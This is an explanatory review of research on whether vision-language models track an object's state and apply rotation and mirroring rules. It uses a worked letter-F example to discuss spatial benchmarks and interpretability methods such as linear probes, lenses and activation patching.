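# Do vision-language models represent an object's state and apply transformation rules in multi-step spatial reasoning?

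## The task, the model and a worked example

Vision-language models (VLMs) are language models that also take images as input. In a multi-step spatial problem, a VLM receives a picture of an object and a list of operations, such as rotating, mirroring or folding it, and must identify the result. A person might solve this by imagining the object and changing the mental image one operation at a time. Whether a VLM does anything comparable is an open question with two parts. The first is whether the numbers inside the model encode the object's state, meaning its shape, position, orientation and visible parts at a given moment. The second is whether the model gets each new state by applying the rule for that operation to the previous state.

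Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether it represents an object's state and applies transformation rules, so they examine the numbers inside the model. Outsiders can do this only when a developer publishes the weights, so most of the work covers open models of roughly 3 to 9 billion parameters, not the leading commercial systems. Some of the most relevant evidence comes from text-only puzzles.

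### From picture to answer

A VLM joins a vision encoder to a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that describes the patch and some of its surroundings. A small network called the projector converts these vectors into image tokens, which have the same format that the language model uses for words. The model combines the image tokens with the question's text tokens (words or pieces of words) in a single sequence, usually with the image first. Each place in that sequence is called a token position.

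The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers. At every position, a layer first uses attention to bring in information from other positions, then processes the vector at that position separately. It adds the result to the existing vector, so information accumulates from layer to layer. The vectors at each layer and position are called the model's activations. A model with 7 billion parameters typically has about thirty layers, with a few thousand numbers in each vector. In the final stage, called the readout, the model converts the top layer's vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the answer token.

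In nearly all of these language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. If the image comes first, its positions cannot contain information about the instructions that follow, so an updated state can appear only at the instruction tokens or after them. The number of layers is also fixed, so a model that must reply with a single token has to fit all its updates into those thirty or so layers, whether the problem has one step or five. A model that writes out its working can spread the updates over several tokens, because each token it writes becomes input for the next and can carry an intermediate result.

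### States, rules and the letter F

Call the object's state at the start s₀ and its state after step t sₜ. A transformation rule gₜ is an operation that takes any state to the next one, so a multi-step problem is a chain of updates:

sₜ = gₜ(sₜ₋₁)

Take the letter F and two rules: R rotates it 90° clockwise, and M mirrors it left to right. However often one applies R and M, and in whatever order, the F ends up in one of eight states: four orientations of the ordinary F and four of the mirrored F. All eight look different because an F has no symmetry. (An H would give only two.)

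Each state therefore needs just two labels. One says whether the letter is mirrored, and the other says how far clockwise an ordinary or mirrored F has to turn from upright to reach the state. R adds 90° to the angle and leaves the first label alone. M switches the first label and also reverses the angle, so that 90° becomes 270° and 180° stays 180°. That reversal is why order matters. Here are two sequences made of the same three operations:

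| Sequence | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R, M, R | ordinary, 90° | mirrored, 270° | mirrored, 0° |
| R, R, M | ordinary, 90° | ordinary, 180° | mirrored, 180° |

The first sequence ends with the F upright but facing left, the same result as applying M once. The second ends with the F flipped top to bottom, so the stem is on the left, the arms point right and the long arm is at the bottom.

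Several operations carried out in order always amount to a single operation, their composite transformation. For R, M, R the composite is M. A model therefore has at least two correct ways to work. It could update the F three times, passing through the states in the table, or it could first combine the rules into M and then mirror the F once, without ever computing the state in which the F lies on its side. Without mistakes, the two methods give the same answer for every possible sequence, so no set of test questions can distinguish them by their answers. The pattern of mistakes gives only limited help in telling them apart, because a longer sequence means more updates for the first method and more rules to combine for the second.

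A model could also answer some questions correctly by taking shortcuts. If it skipped every rotation and applied only the mirroring, it would happen to get R, M, R right but would get R, R, M wrong, so the two sequences together are a better test than either alone. A model that only counted the mirrorings could always determine whether the final F is mirrored, which is enough to answer a multiple-choice question when the correct answer is the only mirrored option.

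*Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model with unrestricted use of a tool for rotating 3D objects reached 97.5% accuracy on a 3D rotation task. The paper attributes this result to matching flat pictures rather than simulating the object in three dimensions. The task came from SpatialViz-Bench, a set of generated puzzles on which humans score about 82% overall, according to Epoch AI's *SpatialViz-Bench* page. The model would therefore look better than people at spatial visualization if judged only by its score.

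To tell the routes apart, researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the state from the activations. They also change the activations during a run to see whether the answer changes.

### The human reference point

Psychologists faced the same difficulty with people and used response times to study it. In *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, Shepard and Metzler (1971) measured how long people took to recognize that two drawings showed the same 3D shape in different orientations. The time increased linearly with the angle between the orientations, and it was no shorter for rotations in the picture plane than for rotations in depth. This result does not establish how people do the task. The most natural interpretation is that they rotate a mental image at a steady rate of about 60° a second, but *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive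 VR Experiments* (2025) presents a neural model that produces roughly the same linear increase in another way. The model compares symbolic descriptions of the shapes and performs rotation in a few discrete actions. At larger angles, the descriptions are more likely to differ, so an action is more likely to be needed. The model cannot directly explain why people are slower at 180° than at 120°.

Response time is not informative for a VLM that answers in one token, because each pass runs through the same layers whatever the angle, but accuracy can still be compared across angles. *4MT-VLM* (2026) tested people and 16 models on recognizing scenes from a new viewpoint, which is related to rotating an object but not the same problem. Human accuracy fell from 100% with no change of viewpoint to 75% at 180°. The models' overall accuracy fell from 61% to 15% at 135°, then rose to 23% at 180°. It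 is not obvious why a process that turned the scene steadily would be more accurate at 180° than at 135°.

### StateSight: a known state behind every picture

To check a model's states against the truth, a researcher has to know the correct state at every step. The simplest way is to generate the problems with a program, as *StateSight* (Lin, August 2026) does. The program draws a state at random and computes both the image shown to the model and the correct answer from it, so the two cannot disagree. Lin uses the term "latent state" for this hidden state of the generating program. The term can be confusing because the benchmark does not measure the model's activations.

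StateSight has 900 items, 300 for each of three tasks. In the cube-net task, the model is shown a flat, unfolded cube with one face highlighted and must name the face that will be opposite it after folding. In the tower task, it counts the cubes in a stack, including hidden ones. In the grid task, it counts connected gray regions on a 10-by-10 board, where diagonal contact does not connect cells. Only the cube-net task requires a transformation, since the other two involve correctly reading a fixed arrangement.

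| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube nets | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
| Cube towers | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Connected grids | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

The 30 human participants saw 60 of the items and could not make sketches. Lin switched off the models' reasoning and allowed only a short reply, so these figures probably understate what the models can do when they can write out their working. Neither model is among the strongest of late 2026.

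Lin also asked both models to explain their answers on 30 items per task. Of the 180 explanations, 64 were correct, 72 misdescribed the picture and 41 followed a wrong procedure. This suggests that the models have more trouble reading the state than reasoning about it. But as Lin points out, the explanations are visible text and need not reflect what caused the answer. Lin's conclusion that the models fail to recover the spatial structure has a similar weakness, because they could also answer wrongly if the structure were present in their activations but the readout didn't use it.

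A companion dataset, StateSight-Steps, adds the intermediate states. It contains 3,600 generated pictures, four for each item. For a tower, these include the height map and slices through each layer. The equivalent for R, M, R would be four drawings of the F, one at the start and one after each operation. Lin offers the dataset for future prompting and training experiments but reports no model results on it. Lin lists rotations as a possible extension.

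### How well leading models do in late 2026

Until recently, vision-language models' scores were uniformly poor. In *Mind the Gap* (Stogiannidis, McDonagh and Tsaftaris, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 scored 20.0% and 20.5% on a four-option mental rotation test, below the 25% expected from guessing. The newest results vary widely between benchmarks. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 84.1% of the spatial tasks in one benchmark and 10% in another.

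The high figure comes from *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). Its 44 hardest tasks involve bricks and mechanical puzzles, such as steering an awkward shape through holes in several walls. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93.2% of them and Gemini 4 Argon 65.9%, while seven other models averaged 25.6%. Each model had one attempt of up to 100 turns per task. It could move the camera, read rulers placed in the scene, keep notes and, after a collision, see what it had hit.

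The low figure comes from *RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026), whose task is closer to the F problem. A program turns a solid object between 6 and 16 times, by 30° each time. The model sees the target outline, the object's current outline and a shaded view of the object, and picks one rotation after another until the outlines overlap by at least 90%. The benchmark defines the object's orientation by an update of the form sₜ = gₜ(sₜ₋₁). Unlike in the F problem, the model sees the object again after every turn, so it does not have to keep track of the intermediate state, only choose which rule to apply next. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, solving 17% of 100 tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved none. Twenty undergraduates succeeded in all 400 of their attempts.

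Ma and colleagues also offer some evidence of what the models were doing instead. GPT-5.6 Sol chose a direction that could bring the object closer to its target orientation 58.8% of the time, compared with 53.8% for random choice and 83.9% for humans. The size of its rotations correlated more strongly with the visible overlap of the outlines than with the true orientation error, while human choices correlated strongly with both. Overlap is a poor guide, because a scripted player that always maximized it solved only 39 of the 100 tasks, while one that always reduced the true orientation error solved all of them. The correlations don't establish how the model chose its rotations, but they are what we would expect if it relied more on a surface cue than on the object's state.

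The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. One plausible cause is that SpaceAct lets a model turn what it sees into numbers. Shi and colleagues tested something close to this on eight tasks with their three strongest models. Giving the models a correct high-level plan raised their average score from 65.1 to 80.3 out of 100, but they still averaged 5.2 collisions per attempt. When the models also received the exact 3D state as data, the score rose to 96.6 and collisions fell to 0.5. So these models can act on a state very well when given it explicitly, and much of the difficulty is in extracting it from images.

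Monjoree and Yan (2026), in *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, found a similar pattern on a standard 30-question test. Each question shows one object before and after a rotation, and the test-taker has to apply the same rotation to a second object. GPT-5.6 scored 13.3%, compared with a human average of 63.6% in an earlier study. With prompts that guided it through the problem in words, it scored between 40% and 48%. Adding coordinate axes to the pictures raised its score to between 96% and 100%. The sample is small. The answers are also online, so the model may have recalled some of them, although recall alone should have helped just as much without the axes.

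Tests with several operations in a row suggest that models mainly get the steps themselves wrong, rather than their order. In the sequential rotations of *Seeing Isn't Orienting* (2026), about 60% of predictions got both the horizontal and the vertical rotation wrong, while only 3.5% just swapped the order. In *MentalBlackboard* (2026), a test of paper folding, no model scored above 25% at predicting the result. Even when models listed the unfolding steps correctly, they made mistakes working out the symmetry that those steps imply. Both papers date from early 2026 and predate the strongest current models.

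The leading commercial models in these comparisons don't have public weights, and the small open models that researchers can examine do far worse, even on one step. In *Readable Yet Unpredictable*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested nine open models, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model a picture of a short string of characters and asked what it would read after a 180° rotation. Six models could read both the original and the rotated picture at least 93% of the time when shown them, but none got above 6.1% when asked to predict the rotated version from the original. Prompts that spelled out the rotation step by step made no consistent difference, and prediction remained much harder than reading when the researchers replaced the pictures with plain text.

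## How to read a variable from activations and test whether it is used

A small open model that gets a rotation problem wrong may still have the correct state in its activations. But probing the activations and changing them can both give misleading results, and problems about transformations add a source of error that most other uses of probes do not have.

### The linear probe

A linear probe predicts one variable, which can be a category or a quantity. If h is the activation vector at one layer and one token position, the probe's prediction is

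ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets. Training adjusts only W and b and leaves the model itself unchanged. For a category, g is the softmax function, which turns a list of scores into probabilities. For a quantity, g leaves the result as it is. The formula is simple on purpose: each category gets a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and the highest sum wins. A variable is decodable if the probe predicts it on held-out examples better than suitable baselines do.

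In the earlier F example, the prompt contains the letter, explanations of the rotation R and the mirroring M, the sequence R, M, R on three lines, and a question about the result. A researcher wants to know whether the activations contain the state after the second operation, which is "mirrored, 270°" if the F starts upright.

Because the image comes first, the model can't represent the state after the second operation until it receives the token for that operation. The line break just after that token is a natural place to probe, because the model has then received the whole instruction. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) probed activations at the line break after each turn in a text-only task, where the model has to track which way a viewer is facing after several turns. A model might also compute the state only after it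 receives the question, so a low score at the line break is a reason to try later positions too.

The researcher then fits a separate probe at every layer. The scores across layers show where the state becomes decodable and where it becomes harder to decode. Picking the best of thirty layers on the test data would inflate the reported score, so the researcher must choose the layer using separate validation examples.

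The labels come from the program that generated the problem. The F has eight possible states, so the probe has eight categories. (If the F could turn by any angle, it would be better to predict the angle's sine and cosine, because a regression on degrees treats 359° and 1° as far apart.)

In a model with 4,000 numbers per activation vector, the probe's weight matrix W has 32,000 weights. With fewer than 4,000 training examples, the probe can usually fit any labels, including random ones, so only its score on held-out examples is informative. How much that score shows depends on which examples the researcher holds out.

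In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) probed VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Each problem shows two photos of an object on a turntable, and the probe classifies the angle of rotation between them as small, medium or large. In the vision encoder, they averaged the vectors of each photo's patches, took the absolute difference between the two averages and trained a linear classifier on it. They also probed the top layer's vector at the last prompt position, which the model uses to produce its answer. The probe and the model's readout are both linear functions of this vector, but they can give different answers.

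Wang and colleagues report scores on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. With three equally weighted categories, 60% correct becomes (60 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3), or 40 on this scale. With this adjustment, readers can compare a three-way probe with a nine-way one.

### Other ways to get a high score

A probe may learn the task itself rather than read out an answer the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For comparison, they assigned each distinct word a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. No rule of grammar links a word to its random tag, so a probe can succeed on this control task only by memorizing each word's tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real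 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe but less than half as selective, which is a good reason to use linear probes. Shrinking the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Considering selectivity can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but more selective on the second.

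For the F, the equivalent would be to assign each sequence of operations a fixed random state. There are only eight sequences of three operations, so almost any probe could memorize them all, and selectivity would be close to zero. There are 64 sequences of six operations, so the researcher can keep some out of the training set entirely and test the probe on those, where memorizing the training sequences doesn't help.

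*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions selectivity as a measure of probe quality. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper disputes the assumption that success on random tags comes from the probe alone. This objection is fair, since the tags depend on word identity, which the activations encode.

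For regressions, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) offers a similar measure, which is one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled targets. If a probe misses the F's angle by 20° on average, and by 90° with shuffled targets, the result is 1 − 20/90, or 0.78.

Shuffling the training labels is a weaker control than Hewitt and Liang's fixed random tags, because it leaves the probe nothing consistent to memorize. When Wang and colleagues shuffled their labels, the vision-encoder probes' scores fell from between 28.4 and 38.9 to between −6.2 and −3.8. This makes a faulty scoring procedure unlikely, but it does not rule out a shortcut, because a probe that relied on a cue correlated with the true labels would also fail when trained on shuffled ones.

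One such cue is the object itself. If the same chair appears in both training and test examples, a probe can learn what that chair looks like at 90°. Wang and colleagues therefore put all pictures of each object in either the training set or the test set. They also trained probes for the model's top layer on photos from a different collection, and these probes still scored between 16.0 and 22.2 on the original test. For the letter problem, a researcher could train a probe on F, G and J and test it on P.

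A probe can also pick up a word in the prompt. Yang and colleagues could decode the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy in most layers, and they point out that this is unsurprising because the prompt states both. Less obviously, the words can give away much of the final state. Suppose every F starts upright and all eight sequences of three operations are equally common. Guessing among the eight states would be right 12.5% of the time. But a probe that detected only the number of Ms, and nothing about the order, could score 75%:

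| Number of Ms | Sequences | Best guess | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | ordinary, 270° | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | mirrored, 180° | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | ordinary, 90° | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | mirrored, 0° | 1 |

So a probe score of 70% would not be evidence that the model had applied the operations in order. Training the same kind of probe on word counts alone gives the baseline score.

A probe trained on several steps at once could also gain accuracy just by detecting the step number, because an F that starts upright can reach only four states in two operations and only the other four in three. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in text-only models. Its probes predict whether activations from a written chain of reasoning will lead to the right answer when copied into another run, and activations from early in the chain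 succeed more often. One of its controls shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position in the chain. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a ranking score where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A probe for the F's state could be tested against the same kind of control, with labels shuffled separately within each step.

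Two further baselines show how much the trained model adds to its input. The raw-pixel baseline is a probe that receives the picture's pixel values instead of activations. If every F has the same font, size and place, eight pictures cover all the starting states, and a linear probe on the pixels will separate them perfectly. Decoding the starting state from the model's activations would then prove little. The comparison is more informative when the letters vary in size and position, because the pixel probe can no longer rely on the same few pixels.

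The untrained-network baseline keeps the model's architecture but replaces its learned weights with random ones. Random layers can preserve information in their input, so a probe may still recover a good deal of it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, recommends comparing probes with ones trained on random representations and warns that a sufficiently complex probe can appear to find a variable in noise. A low score is also inconclusive, because the model might encode the variable in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

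### State or composite transformation?

Even a probe that passes all these checks may not be decoding the object's state. Write Gₜ for the composite of the first t operations. The state after step t is then

sₜ = Gₜ(s₀)

If every F starts upright, s₀ never changes, so each of the eight composites leads to a different one of the eight states. For example, "mirror" always gives "mirrored, 0°", and "mirror, then turn 180°" always gives "mirrored, 180°". The state labels are then the composite labels renamed, so the state probe and the composite probe are the same probe, with the same accuracy and selectivity. More data with upright starts will not separate them.

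This matters because a model can work out the composite from the text without using the picture. To tell the state and the composite apart, the researcher has to vary the starting state independently of the operations. Two starts and two sequences are enough to show why:

| Start | Operations | Composite transformation | Final state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ordinary, 0° | R, M, R | mirror | mirrored, 0° |
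| ordinary, 0° | R, R, M | mirror, then turn 180° | mirrored, 180° |
| ordinary, 180° | R, M, R | mirror | mirrored, 180° |
| ordinary, 180° | R, R, M | mirror, then turn 180° | mirrored, 0° |

With only the upright start, the composite determines the final state. With both starts, each composite leads to two final states equally often, so a probe with access only to the composite would be right 50% of the time. If all eight starts were equally common with every sequence, it would be right 12.5% of the time.

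The varied design also prevents a linear probe from computing the final state itself if the activations contain only the start and the composite, represented separately. Such a probe would add a score for the start to a score for the composite, and the total would have to be positive for "mirrored, 180°" and negative for "mirrored, 0°". But the two problems that end at 0° contain each start once and each composite once, as do the two that end at 180°. Both pairs therefore have the same combined score, so one cannot be positive and the other negative.

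If a linear probe succeeds on all four problems, the activations must contain something that depends jointly on the start and the composite, as we would expect if the model had worked out the resulting state. But random layers can also mix their inputs this way, so the untrained-network baseline is especially important here. Success would also not show whether the model updated the F three times or applied the composite once.

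Varying the starting orientation in only some problems is not enough. If 80% of the Fs start upright, a probe that decodes only the composite can still score 80% by treating every F as if it started upright. Its accuracy on the other 20% would be zero, so results for those problems are worth reporting separately.

Using many different shapes does not solve the problem by itself either. An unfamiliar shape has no agreed upright position, so a researcher may label its orientation relative to the first picture. But a label such as "turned 90° since the first picture" describes the composite transformation, whatever the shape. A better label would describe the figure itself, such as which grid cells it fills after each step.

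The viewpoint task of Yang and colleagues appears to have this confound. Its prompts describe what the viewer sees and then a series of turns, but they don't give a starting compass direction, so the viewer's "absolute orientation" is just the total turn so far. A probe that decodes it could be decoding a running sum of the angles in the text.

### Turning activations into words

Another way to examine activations is to convert them into words with the model's own readout. The logit lens does this by applying the final vocabulary matrix, W_U, to a vector from an earlier layer:

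scores = W_U hₗ

The logit lens applies the model's unembedding matrix to hₗ, the activation vector at layer l, and skips the remaining layers. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The method uses no labels or training, so it has no probe that could learn the task itself.

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same format as the top layer, which is often wrong, especially early in the model. It also finds only what a token can express, and no single token means "mirrored, 270°". The lens might produce "left" or "flipped", but those words could just as well reflect the instruction as the resulting state.

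The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), corrects for the difference in format. A Jacobian is a matrix that describes how small changes in one vector affect another. For each layer, the method computes how small changes in hₗ affect the top layer at the same position and at later ones, then averages the result over positions and about a thousand prompts. The average, Jₗ, goes between the activation and the readout:

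scores = W_U norm(Jₗ hₗ)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. If Jₗ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Averaging over many contexts picks out words that the activation tends to make more likely in general, including words that the model might produce only much later.

That makes the method promising for reading intermediate results. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. At one position in the copied text, the lens gave "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven". The tuned lens, an older method that trains a correction for each layer to match the model's final output, tends to miss such intermediate values and give the final answer instead.

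The Jacobian lens still works one token at a time, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It also captures only part of what the activations contain. In vectors that stood for particular concepts, the part the lens could express accounted for 6–7% of the variance, but it affected the model's answers more than the rest of the vector did. Swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the rest was swapped. The lens could still miss a VLM's representation of shapes if that representation has little to do with words.

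*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned from an outside researcher, reports a successful replication on Qwen 3.6 27B. But the reviewer expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and show others that are not there, and considers it more useful for generating hypotheses than for confirming them. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the plain logit lens did better than the J-lens on all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and on 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. Those models have well under a billion parameters, so the result may not carry over to VLMs ten times larger, but it is still a good reason to run both lenses.

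### Changing the activations

Probes and lenses show what someone can extract from the activations, which may be more than the model uses. Interventions test whether changing the activations changes the answer.

Ablation removes a component or a direction. If w is the direction that a probe uses to distinguish mirrored from ordinary letters, the researcher can subtract the part of h that lies along it:

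h′ = h − (h·w / w·w) w

For example, if h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then h·w = 4 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (1, −1). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input, so the probe can no longer separate the two kinds of letter. Other directions may carry the same information, so researchers often train a new probe and repeat the procedure.

If accuracy drops after researchers remove part of a model's activations, the model probably relied on something in that part. It may not have been the intended variable, because ablation can also damage neighboring information. If accuracy stays the same, the model may have a backup copy of the variable. Removing a random direction of the same kind helps show whether the damage is specific to the direction being tested.

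Steering adds a vector instead:

h′ = h + αv

A common choice for v is the average activation for mirrored letters minus the average for ordinary ones, with α setting the strength. The result would be convincing if the answer changed from "ordinary, 90°" to "mirrored, 90°". If the angle also changes at random, the intervention may have disrupted the model. Even when the angle stays the same, the result shows only that the direction can influence the answer, and the model might not normally use it.

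Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. The researcher runs the model on a donor problem and saves the vector at a chosen layer and token position. The researcher then runs the model on a recipient problem, replaces the vector at the same layer and position with the saved one, and lets the rest of the computation continue. The two prompts should line up token by token, which is one reason to write the operations as single letters.

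Patching between a suitable pair of problems can help separate the state from the composite transformation. In the donor problem, the F starts at 180° and goes through R, M, R, so the composite is M and the F ends as "mirrored, 180°". In the recipient problem, the F starts upright and goes through R, R, R, ending as "ordinary, 270°". If the vector copied from the donor carries the final state, the recipient's answer should become "mirrored, 180°". If the vector carries the composite, and later layers apply it to the recipient's own F, the answer should become "mirrored, 0°".

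The location of a patch affects what the result can show. At the top layer's last position, copying the whole vector always transfers the donor's answer, because the output there depends only on that vector. In a multiple-choice test, a late patch may carry only the letter of the chosen option. Ordering the options differently in the two problems reveals this.

Path patching is more selective because it changes what one component receives from another and leaves other routes unchanged. Yang and colleagues used it to look for important attention heads, the units within a layer that move information between positions. However, there are many possible connections to test. Barez and colleagues note that the sets of components researchers identify typically explain 60–80% of the variation in a behavior, so other routes usually matter too.

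To compare patches, researchers express each one's effect as a share of the difference between the two unmodified runs:

normalized effect = (patched − clean) / (corrupted − clean)

"Clean" is the recipient run without the patch, and "corrupted" is the donor run. Suppose the clean problem is R, M, R, with correct option A, and the corrupted problem is R, R, M, with correct option B. The researcher measures the model's score for A minus its score for B. If this difference is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the normalized effect is (1 − 4)/(−2 − 4), or 0.5. The patch has moved the difference halfway to its value in the corrupted run, but the model still chooses A because the difference is above zero.

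The measure becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted runs have similar scores. With a clean score of 4, a corrupted score of 3.8 and a patched score of 3.5, the effect would be 2.5, even though the score has changed little. It is therefore best to also report the raw scores and the number of changed answers.

All of these interventions need comparisons. For example, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a small network to predict the motion of two colliding objects, changed its internal state once to alter an object's velocity, and let it run for 12 more steps. They compared the outcome with the results of no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. Velocity edits passed these tests, but position edits failed. The equivalent test for the F would be to alter its state in the model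 after the first operation and see whether the model applies the remaining operations to the altered letter.

### What each method can support

| Method | What a positive result supports | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe with controls | The variable is decodable at that layer and position | Whether the model uses it |
| Linear probe for the state, with independently varied starts | The activations contain information that depends jointly on the start and the operations | Whether the model updated the state step by step or applied the composite once |
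| Logit lens | The vector already favors a particular token under the model's readout | Whether that token's meaning plays any part in the computation |
| Jacobian lens | The activation tends to make a particular token more likely, now or later | Whether it does so in this problem, and what the activation contains beyond single tokens |
| Ablation | The answer depends on something in the part removed | Whether that something is the intended variable |
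| Steering | The added direction can change the answer | Whether the model normally uses that direction |
| Activation patching | The copied activations carry information that affects the answer | Whether they carry the state, the composite or the answer itself, unless the paired problems separate these |
| Path patching | A particular connection carries part of the effect | What information it carries, and what other routes contribute |

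## How the object's shape, position and orientation are encoded

Before a model can rotate an F, it needs to encode the F it starts with. Identity is what the object is, here the letter F. Shape is how its parts fit together, here a stem with two arms on the same side. Position is where the object is in the picture, and orientation is which way it faces, including whether it is mirrored.

A vision-language model (VLM) can encode some of an object's properties and not others. For example, it can read a word on a tilted sign without keeping track of the tilt. Training on recognition may even discourage it from tracking orientation, because a chair seen from behind is still labeled a chair. There is good evidence that VLMs encode identity and position, and weaker evidence that they encode orientation. The evidence is weakest for shape, because most experiments use shapes that have names.

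### Shapes with names

In *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) used pictures of two or three colored figures, each a square, circle, triangle, heart, cross or star. To get a vector for "heart", they averaged the activations at the image tokens of all the hearts in 1,000 pictures and subtracted the average for all figures, which mostly removes what hearts have in common with the other figures. Projecting a figure's activations onto this vector measures how strongly they represent "heart".

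Song and colleagues did the same for colors, and found that models can adjust their representations of shape and color separately. When Qwen 2.5 VL 7B was prompted to focus on shape, each figure's activations moved further along the vector for its shape and hardly changed along the vector for its color. Prompting the model to focus on color had the opposite effect. These changes also affect the answer. When the researchers froze the activations of the figure in question from a given layer onward, the model's preference for the correct answer shrank, even if the freeze began in the last few layers.

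The prompts in this study came before the picture, so the image tokens could attend to them. If an instruction to rotate the object also came before the picture, the image tokens could in principle encode the rotated object. Song and colleagues did not try this.

A vector for "heart" could also be just a category label that doesn't encode the heart's outline, such as where the point and the two lobes are. A label is enough to name the figure, but a model that has to rotate an unfamiliar arrangement of blocks needs to represent where the blocks are relative to each other.

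### Rotated copies and mirror images

In *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems*, Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues (2025) tested unfamiliar shapes, but only in vision encoders with no language model attached. They made seven datasets of 20,000 picture pairs. The second picture shows the same thing from another angle in half the pairs and a mirror image in the other half. Some datasets use figures of five to nine cubes modeled on those of Shepard and Metzler. Others use strings of three to six characters, including some in an invented alphabet, or pieces of fruit on a table.

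The study compares four kinds of encoder, each in three sizes:

| Encoder | Training task | Training images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ViT | Name the category of an image | About 14 million |
| CLIP | Match images with their captions | About 2 billion |
| DINOv2 | Give matching outputs for altered versions of one image, without labels | 142 million |
| DINOv3 | As DINOv2, with an addition that stabilizes the vectors for individual patches | 1.7 billion |

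Mason and colleagues averaged all the patch vectors at every layer to get one vector per picture. They then trained a small neural network to decide from two such vectors whether a pair of pictures showed a rotation or a mirror image. Such a network can learn more of the task itself than a linear probe can, and they report no control task to measure how much it did. But they used the same kind of network throughout, so differences between encoders and between layers are still informative.

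CLIP and the two DINO encoders generally did better than ViT, and most encoders did best in their middle layers. For cube figures seen from the same height, all of them did better than chance at some layer, but most had lost the information by the final layers, with DINOv3 the main exception. When the viewpoint's height could also vary, only the largest DINOv3 had any success, and only around layer 18. Accuracy also fell as the angle between the two views increased.

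An encoder could pass this test without encoding orientation if its code for handedness stayed the same under rotation. Mason and colleagues tested orientation more directly by rotating a cube figure through 360° and plotting the activations of the largest DINO encoders in two dimensions. At layer 16, the points formed a smooth ring in order of angle. Any encoding that changes gradually with the picture should produce some kind of ring, since a full turn ends where it began, but no such ring appeared at layer 3.

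Mason and colleagues suggest that training on categories teaches ViT to ignore viewpoint. This is plausible, but the encoders also differ in other ways, including the number of training images, which differs more than a hundredfold between ViT and DINOv3. Training without labels is not sufficient, because another encoder, trained to fill in hidden parts of images, failed at every layer. The DINO encoders are also trained to produce similar outputs for an image and its horizontal flip, which ought to make mirror images harder to tell apart.

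The decline in the final layers could matter for VLMs because the projector normally receives only the encoder's last layer. An encoder could therefore distinguish an F from its mirror image in its middle layers without the language model receiving that information.

### A location vector at the object's name

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that VLMs encode an object's position both at the image tokens and at the object's name in the question (*Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*).

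One study ran a model on a photo and on its mirror image, with the same question each time, such as whether the dog is to the left or right of the cat. It then copied activations from the mirrored run into the original run, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved toward the mirrored one. Copying the activations of the image tokens had a strong effect in early layers, which faded in later ones. Copying those of all the text tokens had an increasing effect in later layers. Copying only those of the object names had an effect in a narrow band of middle layers. This is consistent with location information passing from the image tokens to the object names, and from there to the rest of the text.

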